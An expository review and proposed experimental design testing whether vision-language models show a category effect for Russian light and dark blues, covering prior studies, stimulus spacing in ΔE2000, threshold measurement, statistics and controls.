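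Whether a model has seen the question partly determines what its description of an image leaves out. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking to describe only the details relevant to a question, then to answer from that description without the image. It answered 36.7% of 1,000 questions correctly. A clothes shop that captions its shirts in advance can't tailor the captions to each customer's question, so the caption for a navy shirt may say only "blue".

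A model may also be unable to describe what it can draw, as Aerni and colleagues found with invented people. The same was true of abstract shapes with invented names, which Janus-Pro described correctly only about 23% of the time.

### Matching shapes from separate descriptions

Fuller descriptions can preserve much of what an image shows. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models an image with four panels and asked which of panels B, C and D contained the same shape as panel A. The matching shape often had a different colour, texture or orientation. In a text-only version, one model described each shape separately, and a second model chose from the descriptions. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

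The table shows the percentage of correct matches for unfamiliar shapes, which the researchers had extracted from photographs.

| Shapes and backgrounds | Gemini 1.5 Pro, images | Gemini 1.5 Pro, text only | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours, same orientation | 97 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Plain colours, rotated | 90 | 84 | 94 | 90 |
| Textured, same orientation | 78 | 80 | 89 | 86 |
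| Textured, rotated | 58 | 68 | 79 | 77 |

Across all nine versions of the test, Gemini averaged 86% both with the images and with only the text descriptions. GPT-4o averaged 94% with the images and 91% with the descriptions. The descriptions therefore kept most of the information the models could use, but not everything in the images, since people and a small network trained for the task scored 100%.

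The models may not have matched shapes by words when they had the images, since two methods can reach the same total while failing on different trials. If the models relied on names, familiar outlines, such as those of cars and cats, should have helped more in the text-only version than with images. With rotated shapes in plain colours, familiar outlines raised Gemini's score by 5 points with images and 8 with text. With textures, the gains were 19 points with images and 12 with text, so there was no consistent pattern.

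Gemini scored 10 points higher on the hardest version when it worked from text descriptions. Describing the shapes may have helped it ignore their textures, or one shape at a time may have been easier to process than four panels at once. The text-only version made both changes, so a fair comparison would also show the panels one at a time without asking for descriptions.

We can also infer little about similar colours from this result. The wrong candidates were random shapes, so even a rough description, such as "narrow and ragged", could often rule them out. Neighbouring blues differ slightly in only one or two respects, and if the description misses that difference, the second model can only guess. Eppel and colleagues found a related problem with shapes. Errors often arose because a model described the same shape differently when its texture or orientation changed.

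### Writing first, with the image still there

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested six VLMs for an effect like verbal overshadowing, in which describing something can make it harder to recognise. In each of 500 problems, a model saw a computer-generated face and had to find another picture of the same person among pictures of four other people. Everyone in a problem had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type.

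All six models did worse when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. A description limited to the obvious attributes would fit every candidate, just as one colour name can fit several shades, so a model that relied on it would have to guess. The experiment therefore shows that writing before answering can reduce performance when the obvious words do not separate the options, but it did not include options that those words do separate. In a later experiment by Shahgir and colleagues that included this comparison, writing reduced accuracy for squiggles but not for common shapes.

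The parallel with people is loose, because the witnesses in the robbery experiments had to rely on memory, while a VLM keeps its vectors for the image as it writes. If writing a description lowers the model's accuracy, the model must be making poorer use of information it still has.

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers on 12 kinds of task. Their study covers far more than faces, though they did not present it as a test of verbal overshadowing. Written reasoning lowered average scores by 4.6% for locating objects, 4.8% for counting them and 3.3% for questions that required outside knowledge. It raised them by 6.1% for mathematics and 4.9% for questions about several images.

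The improvement with several images is relevant because matching colours can also mean comparing images. The models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. They would have to do much the same with Liu and colleagues' faces, but there writing made them perform worse. The most likely explanation for the different results is that descriptions help when they capture the relevant difference between the images. This would also fit GPT-4o's large improvement on ColorBench when it reasoned in writing about images with altered colours.

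Models also seem to check the image less as they write. Jin and colleagues divided each piece of written reasoning into ten parts and used GPT-4.1 to find expressions of doubt about the model's logic or its reading of the image. Doubts about logic were most common in the middle, while doubts about the image declined steadily. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) attributes more than half of the failures in written reasoning to misread visual details.

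*Position* (2025) argues that current VLMs in effect reason only about text once they begin to write, and so lose visual details that are hard to describe. An experiment in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this claim is too strong. The researchers cut off Qwen2.5-VL-32B's access to the image vectors partway through an answer, but kept everything it had already computed. When the model was reasoning in writing to count objects of a particular colour, losing access early made it less accurate, so it was still using the image as it wrote.

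Text listing every object's colour could replace the image. When the researchers supplied such a list, without the count, cutting off the image no longer reduced accuracy. A list that omitted the colours did not have this effect, and neither did unrelated text of the same length.

The model's own words had a similar effect. In a two-question task, the model first identified which quarter of the image contained a certain object, then counted the objects of one colour in that quarter. Blocking access to the image before the model had written down the relevant colours reduced accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no measurable effect.

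While the model was answering, the researchers also replaced the image vectors with those from a copy of the scene in which some objects had different colours. This moved the model's answers towards the count in the altered scene if it had not yet written the colours down, but had no measurable effect afterwards.

A model comparing two blues might likewise stop using their shades after writing "both are blue". But Osaka and colleagues used colours with clearly different names, so the words contained all the information the task required. The researchers also could not tell whether writing the words caused the change, because the model might have reached its answer while writing.

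The visible text alone also did not determine how much the model depended on the image. In one comparison, the researchers gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer, then cut off its access to the image. This lowered its score by 6 points if it had been able to use the image while processing the question, and by 14 if it had not. Two systems can therefore produce identical descriptions and still differ in what they retain from the image.

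### When the text and the image disagree

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs images with a correct description, a misleading one or unrelated text, and warned the models that the text might be wrong. With misleading descriptions, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on general questions about photographs fell from 86% to 51%, and GPT-4o's fell from 78% to 71%. Claude Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, going from 67% to 68%.

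To measure reliance on text, the researchers took the questions where a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. They then calculated

text preference = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the image)

With misleading descriptions, text preference was 83% for Claude Haiku and 10% for Claude Sonnet, so models from the same company can differ greatly. Instructions made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image.

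Models relied more on the text when it came before the image. Deng and colleagues suggest that VLMs inherit this bias from their language models. But text that comes first can also alter the image's vectors, so the order effect alone does not show whether the text changed the visual information or only which source the model relied on.

The misleading descriptions contradicted the images outright, so the results show which source a model follows but not how it weighs two sources that nearly agree. Xie and Alanwar studied this with a cue-conflict experiment on six VLMs. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from an image and a sentence. Xie and Alanwar made the image less reliable by blurring the marker and adding noise, and made the sentence less reliable by having it give a wider range of positions. On some trials, the two sources differed by 0.05 or 0.10 on the ruler's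 scale.

The weight *w* that a model gives the image follows from

answer = *w* × position in the image + (1 − *w*) × position in the text

If the marker is at 0.50 in the image and 0.60 in the text, and the model answers 0.57, then *w*, the weight on the image, is 0.3. The researchers compared these weights with those of an ideal observer, which weights each source by its reliability, as in Cibelli and colleagues' model of colour memory.

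Xie and Alanwar estimated how reliable the image was from each model's own errors with the image alone. Because the sentence gave a range, they calculated an ideal weight for the image by treating every position in the range as equally likely. They then measured how much each model's actual weight on the image rose per unit increase in the ideal weight, so a perfect observer would score 1. All six models relied more on the image when the ideal weight was higher, but none adjusted enough. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.82, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.69, and the other four scored between 0.11 and 0.43.

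The average weights also don't show how the models reached their answers. Between 39% and 78% of answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model with an average weight of 0.3 might copy the text on most trials and read the image on the rest, without combining the two. A model shown a blue patch labelled "dark blue" could do the same, so an experimenter would need to examine individual answers as well as the average.

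Models can rely too heavily on the image as well as on the text. When the image was clean, Qwen3-VL-32B gave it a weight of 0.70, even though the sentence stated an exact position and so needed no visual estimate. When the researchers removed the ruler's markings, five models almost ignored the image, giving it average weights between 0.00 and 0.07, compared with ideal weights between 0.02 and 0.20.

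The image had more influence in Xie and Alanwar's experiment with recoloured objects. They altered photographs to show things such as a purple banana, then asked models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". On clear photographs, the models gave the altered colour 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 4 to 9 percentage points. In five of the six models, the name had a larger relative effect when the researchers removed colour from the photograph.

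Text mattered less for the bananas, perhaps because the word "banana" only suggests yellow, while the sentence about the ruler gave a position that the model could repeat. A caption that calls a patch "dark blue" is more like the ruler sentence, because it supplies a possible answer.

### Telling a model that its vision is blurred

Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, found a case where text had no effect on recognition. In one condition, 14 VLMs named objects in clear photographs after reading that they had poor eyesight, such as 20/165 vision. In the other, they saw photographs blurred to match that eyesight. People could only guess what the most blurred photographs showed, but models told they had the equivalent eyesight still named 84% to 98% of the clear photographs correctly.

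Blurring the photographs lowered accuracy in all 14 models, and in seven of them the drop was about as large as in people. Three leading models also predicted most of the loss when Chen asked them how well people with each level of eyesight would do. The description did not make these models fail in the same way, even though they had the relevant knowledge.

Chen also trained probes on the internal vectors of three open models. The probes could identify the object as easily when the description of poor eyesight came before the image as when it was left out. Blurring the image itself removed most of the information about the object.

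These results are consistent with the evidence that models copy text, because a description of poor eyesight, unlike a misleading caption, contains no wrong object name to copy. Some words could still affect visual vectors. Song, Lepori and Pavlick found that an instruction to focus on colour strengthened the colour part of a VLM's vectors, so a colour name might have an effect that a description of blur does not.

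Another of Chen's tests shows that text can change answers about colour. Three models had to put 15 coloured caps in order of hue. People with normal colour vision produce a smooth sequence, while each type of colour blindness produces a characteristic set of mistakes. When Chen told the models that they had one of three types, Claude Opus 5.5 made the mistakes characteristic of that type on 44 of 60 trials, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 37 and GPT-6 Sol on 13. No model made these mistakes without being told it was colour blind.

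Claude and Gemini were both right on all 20 trials for green-blindness. For red-blindness, Claude was right on only 7 of 20 and Gemini on 2, and both usually gave the green-blind order instead. When Chen altered the colours themselves to simulate each type, the three models scored between 54 and 59 out of 60. The descriptions therefore seem to have made the models draw on information about colour blindness, some of it wrong, without changing how they processed the colours. Similarly, a model told to answer as a Russian speaker might draw on the information that Russian speakers distinguish two blues and answer accordingly.

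### Changing the language of the prompt

A prompt in another language can supply different words for the same image without assigning the model a role. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called M²BIND. Each image shows two objects, such as a cyan cube and a yellow cone. The text says that the cyan object contains item P and the yellow object contains item I, then asks which item the cone contains. To answer, a model has to find the cone, identify its colour and look up the item linked to that colour. The information can be in one language and the question in another.

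The researchers tested a LLaVA model on eight languages. It was right 99.5% of the time when everything was in English, but only 90% of the time when the information was in Mandarin and the question was in Arabic. The average difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong items also fell, from 5.45 to 2.80, which corresponds to typical odds in favour of the right item falling from about 230:1 to about 16:1. Accuracy stayed at 98% or above when both languages were Germanic or both were Romance.

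Part of this decline may come from how the model splits text into tokens. Arabic prompts needed about 28% more tokens than English ones, and 12% of the Arabic prompts exceeded the model's limit, so the model received only part of them. It might then fail because a necessary sentence was missing, regardless of how Arabic affected its use of colour. The token analysis gives a drop of 2.55 in the log-probability difference between English and Arabic prompts, but the main results imply a drop of only 0.90 for the same comparison.

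The effect of mixing languages depends heavily on the model. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed a different pattern. Its accuracy was at least 95% in every combination. Its log-probability difference was largest when the information was in English and the question in Arabic, and smallest when both were in Mandarin.

M²BIND tests whether a model can connect a colour with its name, not whether it can tell similar shades apart. Its six colours are red, blue, green, yellow, cyan and purple, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not include Russian or Greek among its languages. A model could therefore pass the benchmark while treating every shade of blue alike.

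No published study appears to have run the Russian-blues task on a VLM. The closest is a small experiment by Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*. They asked PALO, a multilingual VLM, in English, Chinese and Russian, to compare two areas of the same colour that people see as different because the backgrounds differ in brightness.

For each language, Mao and colleagues also counted how often the training text described a colour more precisely than with its basic name, as in "dark red" or "sky blue". In English, 50.7% of mentions of red included such a modifier. The model's answers tended to match the pixel values more often for colours that were more often described precisely. In Russian, they counted every mention of blue as specific, because the language has separate words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*).

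This fits the idea that a richer colour vocabulary helps a model compare shades, but the evidence is a correlation across a few colours in three languages. Colours with more detailed descriptions may also appear in more images or more varied ones, which could help the model even if the words have no effect. The illusion does not require language, since networks trained only on images were also less accurate when the backgrounds were misleading.

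The experiment also did not compare pairs of blues on opposite sides of the border between *goluboy* and *siniy* with equally spaced pairs on the same side. If two areas were both *goluboy*, having a separate word for *siniy* would not help to tell them apart. PALO's Russian answers therefore cannot show whether it has a category effect at the border.

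## A test modelled on the Russian-blues experiment: stimuli, task and measure

A direct test for a category effect in a VLM needs pairs of blues that are equally far apart, some on the same side of the border between *siniy* and *goluboy* and others across it. The experimenter must also know where that border falls for each model. The proposed design below combines the matching task from the Russian-blues experiment with methods that researchers have already used to measure VLMs' visual abilities.

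### Choosing and spacing the colours

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes published coordinates for all the colours in their Moscow experiment, so their two series are a convenient starting point. The blues run from dark (colour 2) to light (colour 16). The blue-greens change only in hue and cross a more widely accepted border, so they can be used to check whether the test detects an effect there.

The researchers chose these colours for a laboratory monitor, but a VLM receives image files, normally in sRGB, the standard colour space for screens. Colours 6 to 13 of the 15 blue-greens have red values slightly below zero in sRGB, which a file would store as zero. The Moscow participants put the border at about colour 9.8, so the file would distort the series where the effect should appear. Lowering the chroma, CIELAB's measure of distance from grey, from 36 to 30 solves this. The three darkest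 blues have the same problem and are best left out.

The spacing also needs correcting. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes originally spaced their blues evenly in CIELUV, a different colour space. The 2000 version of ΔE is

ΔE₂₀₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

where ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are corrected differences in lightness, chroma and hue, and the S terms are weights, as *HueManity* (2025) explains. R_T is a further correction that matters mainly for blues.

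By this formula, blues two steps apart differ by 5.2 near the dark end (colours 5 and 7), 5.8 at the border (10 and 12) and 5.4 at the light end (14 and 16). The border pair differs most partly because the formula gives most weight to lightness differences between colours of medium lightness. An experimenter who copied the series could therefore find a small category effect in a model that had not been trained on Russian.

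A series can be respaced by calculating several hundred closely spaced colours along it, adding up ΔE₂₀₀₀ from each to the next, and picking colours at equal intervals of the running total. The differences should be checked again after rounding, because files store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

A single series has few distinct pairs at the border, but scaling its chroma to anywhere between 80% and 100% of the original gives many more. Raising the chroma above the original would be riskier, because Ehab and colleagues found that encoders matched human thresholds for blues especially badly when the colours were vivid.

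### Making and checking the images

Each image shows a square, X, above two others on a grey background, and one of the lower squares is the same colour as X. If the matching squares were exact copies, a model could succeed by detecting identical pixels, as Zhang pointed out about the squiggles. The test prevents this by adding a small random amount, with a standard deviation of about 2, to the red, green and blue values of every pixel. In a square 100 pixels wide, this typically changes the average of each value by only 0.02, so the colours still match.

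The squares should also vary between images in size, for example 96, 128 or 192 pixels wide, and in position, by a few pixels at random. Otherwise their edges would always fall in the same place on the encoder's grid of patches.

Software may shrink, compress or recolour an image before it reaches the encoder. PNG files are safer than JPEGs, which discard some colour detail. With an open model, the experimenter can take the numbers that enter the encoder, undo any rescaling, average the values in each square and recalculate ΔE₂₀₀₀. If the colour differences have changed by more than about 5%, the images need a different size or format.

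Companies rarely let anyone inspect this step in their commercial models, but the experimenter can repeat some trials at another image size and see whether accuracy changes. The experimenter should also use the API, the interface for programs, instead of a chat app. A result from one interface may not hold in another. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, asked four commercial systems which way each letter E on an eye chart pointed. With a prompt that explained how to work out the direction, Claude was right 98.6% of the time through the API, 25 to 27 percentage points more often than in the chat app. Removing the explanation lowered its API score to 50.1% but raised its chat scores by 8 to 9 points.

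### Finding each model's border

The naming test comes first so that the experimenter can choose pairs around each model's own border. Unlike a person, a VLM carries nothing over between API conversations, so the naming test cannot influence the main task if each question starts a new conversation.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked models what they would call a colour in everyday language, without codes or explanations. An open question shows whether a model uses both *siniy* and *goluboy* unprompted. The two words must count as separate terms, as they do in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. *Svetlo-siniy* ("light *siniy*") needs its own category because it could fall on either side of the border. Inflected forms must also count, since *siniy* becomes *sinyaya* when it describes a feminine noun.

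The model then chooses between the two names for each colour, with the names in both orders. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used choices of this kind for pictures between a duck and a rabbit, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers. For the blues, the curve is

P(*goluboy*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − b)))

where *s* is a colour's position in the series, *b* is the border and *k* is how sharply the name changes. If *k* is 1.5, a colour one step lighter than the border gets the name *goluboy* 82% of the time.

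The experimenter should decide which models qualify before looking at any matching results. A reasonable rule is to require a model to choose *siniy* at the dark end and *goluboy* at the light end, each at least 90% of the time. The experimenter should repeat the test in every language of the experiment and at the lowest and highest chroma, since the border may move. The experimenter should also ask for the name of X in some of the three-square images to check whether neighbouring colours move the border.

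### Measuring thresholds

Equal steps in ΔE₂₀₀₀ may be unequal for a model, and so may equal distances between pixel values. In the test by Yue and colleagues, the two measures gave different results for four of the 24 sets of patches, and no model's answers consistently matched the pixel-value results. The experimenter therefore has to measure each model's thresholds.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured contrast thresholds by showing eight open VLMs faint patterns and asking whether a pattern was visible. A model's threshold was the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time. They worded the question in 25 ways, for example replacing "pattern" with "texture", and found that the estimates depended heavily on the wording. Answers changed most in the InternVL2.5 models and less in LLaVA-1.5.

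In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared an image with increasingly distorted copies until the model being tested reported a difference. To guard against unstable answers, they accepted that level of distortion only if the model also reported a difference at the next two levels, and they used a second model to check that the first model's explanation did not contradict its answer. In a pilot study, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in contrast 75% of the time even when the changes were too small for people to notice. This could reflect very sensitive vision or a tendency to answer "yes".

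A choice between two options avoids this problem, because a model that cannot see the difference will be right only half the time. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) set the threshold at 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfect performance, for a model that compared correlations in images. Accuracy then follows a curve such as

P(correct) = 1/2 + 1/2 (1 − e^(−(d/α)^β))

where *d* is the colour difference and the experimenter fits α and β to the answers. If α is 3 and β is 2, the threshold is a difference of 2.5. When trials are expensive, an adaptive method needs fewer of them. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes one that uses steps of different sizes. Raising the difference by three units after each error and lowering it by one after each correct answer settles at 75%.

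The matching task itself is a bad source of thresholds for respacing. If names helped a model to match colours across the border, its thresholds would be lower there. Respacing would then move those colours closer together and remove the effect.

A better task is one in which names help less, such as a version of Grandison and colleagues' divided circles. The model receives an image of a circle made of two slightly different shades and classifies the line between them as vertical or horizontal. Testing the model first on a black and white circle can show whether it can follow the instructions.

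The experimenter measures thresholds at about ten points, leaves out those nearest the border, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve gives the new spacing. If the threshold is 2 at the dark end and 3 at the light end, a difference of 2 at the dark end counts as equal to a difference of 3 at the light end. If the model is more sensitive at the border than the curve predicts, the experimenter should report that as a result and leave the spacing unchanged. The main comparison should use both the ΔE₂₀₀₀ spacing and the new spacing, in case an effect depends on the choice.

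### Matching the colours

The model is shown the three squares and answers a question such as "Which of the lower squares, 1 or 2, is exactly the same colour as the upper square?" The question contains no colour names. Numbers are better labels than letters because the Russian А and В look like the Latin A and B but are different characters, so a model would choose between different tokens in each language.

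Every pair appears in eight versions, because either colour can be X, its match can be on the left or the right, and the left square can be number 1 or number 2. A bias towards one side or one number therefore cannot raise a model's overall accuracy. The two colours should be about one threshold apart, so that accuracy averages about 75% and can rise or fall.

Using only one wording of the question would be risky. In Wasif and colleagues' experiment, an explanation of how to read each E raised the accuracy of Grok's fast mode by 24.9 points but lowered Gemini's by 7.6. Testing about 20 wordings, each translated by a fluent speaker, would show how much a result depends on phrasing. Where possible, the model should answer without writing out its reasoning first, because that reasoning could contain colour names.

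### Scoring the answers

The main measure is the percentage of correct answers. Some models also reveal the probability of each possible answer, which gives a finer measure, the log-probability margin:

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

If an answer consists of several tokens, their log-probabilities are added together, as Chakraborty and colleagues did.

The margin can show a difference that the answers alone don't. Suppose a model's margin is 1.4 when the match is number 1 and −0.2 when it is number 2. It answers "1" both times, so it is right only half the time. But averaging the two margins cancels out its preference for "1" and leaves a margin of 0.6 in favour of the right answer.

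Margins also change for reasons unrelated to colour categories. Chakraborty and colleagues' LLaVA model was equally accurate with prompts entirely in French or entirely in English, but its average margin was slightly smaller in French (5.25, compared with 5.45 in English). The experimenter should therefore keep the model and language the same when comparing pairs across the border with pairs on one side of it.

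### Why response time and reasoning length are poor substitutes

A VLM's response time mostly depends on the hardware and the length of its answer, so it cannot substitute for human reaction time. Wasif and colleagues timed answers with a stopwatch and note that their measurements also included the time operators spent handling each trial.

The number of reasoning tokens is a more promising substitute for reaction time. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) gave models classic search tasks, such as finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Across 16 conditions, the number of tokens GPT-5.5 used correlated with human reaction time at 0.73. The correlation for Claude Opus 4.8 was only 0.21, because it usually answered after about five tokens.

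Another of Wick's tasks shows that token counts alone can be misleading, because the same difficulty made one model write more and another make more errors. The models had to say whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones. When there was none, GPT-5.5 was always right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it looked for a vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude used few tokens in both searches, but was right on only 51 of 100 trials when looking for a tilted bar, compared with 96 when looking for a vertical one.

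Reasoning length also tracks human reaction time in some tasks without images. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation after controlling for question length. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which used content moderation decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual items but much higher for averages over similar items. That study also notes that OpenAI's o3 reported reasoning tokens in blocks of 64. The Russian speakers' advantage was about 10% of their reaction time, so this rounding could easily hide a similar percentage change in the length of a short piece of reasoning.

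It is also unclear what the length measures. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls it a coarse proxy for the cost of computation. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), the length depended on how far a maze differed from the training examples rather than on the maze's complexity. A model might therefore write more about blues in Russian only because it had seen fewer Russian examples.

### Comparing the pairs

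Pairs across the border should be compared with equally spaced pairs on both its darker and lighter sides. A plot of accuracy against position will show whether any peak is at the border, and whether one end of the series is simply easier. For the statistical test, a suitable model is

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × crosses + β₂ × *d* + pair + prompt + model

where "crosses" is 1 if the border lies between the two colours and 0 if it does not, and *d* is their distance in thresholds. The last three terms allow some pairs, wordings and VLMs to be easier or more accurate than others, and β₁ measures the category effect. The size of this effect should also be free to vary between VLMs. With only a few VLMs, it is safer to report each one separately as well.

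Ignoring the variation between pairs can create a false effect, as it did at the blue-green border in the Moscow experiment.

### How many trials?

To detect a difference between two accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a model is right 75% of the time across the border and 70% within a category, the sum in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.21 = 0.3975. The result is about 1,250 trials per condition, or 2,500 in total. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind.

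Showing one pair 1,250 times would not be enough. New noise, a new position or a higher temperature might vary the answers, but they would still concern the same two colours, which might be unusually easy for that model. If each pair appears *m* times and answers to the same pair have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent trials is effectively

total trials / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If trials with the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,250 trials with one pair give only about as much information as ten independent trials. About 270 different pairs per condition, each in all eight versions, would give as much as about 1,270 independent trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error, which is equivalent to having less than a ninth as many independent questions.

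Pairs with nearly the same colours are not fully independent either, so the experimenter should use pilot data to simulate the whole analysis before choosing the number of pairs. Testing whether the category effect differs between two languages takes even more trials. Detecting a 5-point difference between two category effects requires about 2,500 independent trials in each of the four combinations of language and pair type, or 10,000 for each VLM. Using the same pairs in both languages can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between pairs then largely cancel out.

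## Controls that separate words from vision, and how to read the results

A model that matched blues more accurately across the border between *siniy* and *goluboy* would show a category effect, but the names might not be the cause. The encoder might separate those shades better, or the shades might still be slightly unevenly spaced. To narrow down the cause, an experimenter can repeat the trials under different conditions and see when the effect changes.

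Results should be judged by the size of the category effect rather than by overall accuracy, because a condition can make every pair harder. In *Categorical Biases in Perceiving Spatial Relations*, a verbal second task lowered people's overall accuracy more than a visual one did, but there was no sign that it lowered accuracy more when the positions were easy to name. Likewise, if a condition lowers a VLM's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 for pairs that cross the category border and from 0.70 to 0.60 for pairs within a category, the category effect is still 0.10.

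### What the model writes before it answers

In the simplest condition, the model answers immediately, so the first thing it writes is "1" or "2". Because it writes no colour names before answering, written names cannot cause a category effect, although names represented in the hidden layers still could.

In another condition, the model describes the three squares freely before it answers. If the category effect grows, the cause may be the colour names in the description or the extra computation the model does while writing it.

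Irrelevant text of equal length tests this explanation. Even meaningless text can help. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler such as rows of dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a text model, on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, but filler placed before the question did not help. Filler also did not help in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), which tested written plans for generating images. The images scored 0.88 without a plan, 0.83 with filler and 1.27 with the model's own plan.

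Colour-matching experiments therefore also need to measure the effect of filler. The filler should take the description's place and have the same number of tokens. Asking the model for a longer or shorter description is no substitute, because such prompts also change what the model writes, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out. An accurate description of the squares' sizes and positions, with no mention of colour, is a closer control than filler because the model can write it only by using the image.

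The model can also describe the colours in numbers, such as red, green and blue values, which don't divide the series where the colour names do. If the category effect appears after a description in words but not after one in numbers, the boundary between the colour names is the likely cause.

Numerical answers can also introduce borders, because the model may round them. If it rounds to the nearest ten, 41 and 44 both become 40, but 47 becomes 50. The experimenter should plot the model's values against the true ones. A jump at the border between *siniy* and *goluboy* would suggest that the model chose a name first and then wrote a typical value for it.

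To compare Russian and English descriptions, the experimenter keeps the question the same and changes only the description's language. A larger effect after Russian descriptions would suggest that the Russian words caused the difference, provided the English descriptions do not make the same distinction with "light blue" and "dark blue".

Finally, one copy of the model can describe the squares, and a second copy can answer from the descriptions without the image. Because the second copy can't use the image directly, its answers show how large a category effect the text can produce by itself. The first copy should receive and describe one square at a time. If it received all three together, its description might include a visual comparison, such as that the left square is slightly darker than the top one. If the model does no better with the image and the descriptions than with the descriptions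 alone, it is probably making little use of the image.

### Supplying the wrong word

The experimenter can also supply the right name for the upper square, the wrong name, an unrelated word or no word at all. The pixels stay the same, so uneven spacing cannot explain a difference between these conditions.

Suppose the upper square is *siniy*, but the text calls it *goluboy*. If one candidate is *siniy* and the other *goluboy*, a model that relies on the word will choose the wrong one more often. If both candidates are *siniy*, the word should matter less, because *goluboy* describes neither.

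This resembles the Stroop effect, in which a written colour word interferes with naming the colour of the ink. Xie and Alanwar cite the original experiment, in which people took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 mismatched colour words and 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares. But relying on the text may be reasonable for a VLM, since people usually label things correctly. Even if the wrong word changed the model's answers, that would not show that the model uses colour names when nobody supplies them.

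### Measuring the vision encoder alone

Qwen3-VL's encoder never receives the prompt, so its vectors for an image are the same in every condition described so far. The experimenter can compare the vectors for the three squares and pick the candidate whose vector is closest to that of the upper square. If this produces as large a category effect as the full model does, the prompt is not needed to explain the effect, although the training captions might be.

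Finding no category effect in the encoder is harder to interpret. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) found that further training could make an object's usual colour harder to read from a VLM's encoder, even though the information reappeared at a later stage. The study used linear probes, which read information from weighted sums of a vector's numbers and can miss information stored in other forms.

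Experimenters should test several of the encoder's layers and use more than one measure of distance. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) recommends both for its own study of word learning, along with a control encoder with random weights. A random encoder has never learned from captions, so a category effect in such an encoder would have to come from the pixel values or the encoder's architecture.

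### How closely these conditions resemble verbal interference

None of these conditions closely matches the digit task that removed the Russian speakers' advantage. Requiring an immediate answer is like asking people not to speak aloud, who can still name the colours silently. Filler can improve a model's performance, so it doesn't reliably occupy the model the way digits occupy a person.

The experimenter could give the model eight digits to recall after each answer. A person has to rehearse the digits, but they remain available in a VLM's context. There is little reason to think they would compete with colour names, so a category effect that survived this task would be weak evidence that the effect doesn't depend on words.

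Supplying colour names is closer to a human experiment, because people can also hear or read a colour name before they judge a colour. Perry and Lupyan describe this as the reverse of verbal interference, because it strengthens the contribution of language instead of weakening it.

The best match for verbal interference is to remove colour-word information from the model's hidden layers while it answers. Removing the same amount of unrelated information serves as the control, like the grid task in people. Both removals should affect the same layers and positions and change the vectors by the same amount. This method is more precise than giving people a second task, but it does not reproduce the effort of doing two things at once.

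### Why changing the prompt language is weak evidence

Asking a model the same question about the same image in Russian and in English may change more than the words. The two prompts may split into different numbers of tokens. The model may also be less proficient in Russian, or follow Russian instructions less reliably, for example by answering in English.

Results can also depend on which part of the prompt is in which language. In M²BIND, the test that linked colours to items, Chakraborty and colleagues found an average log-probability margin of 3.40 when the description was in English and the question in Arabic, and 3.75 when the languages were swapped. Experimenters should therefore vary the language of the description and that of the question separately.

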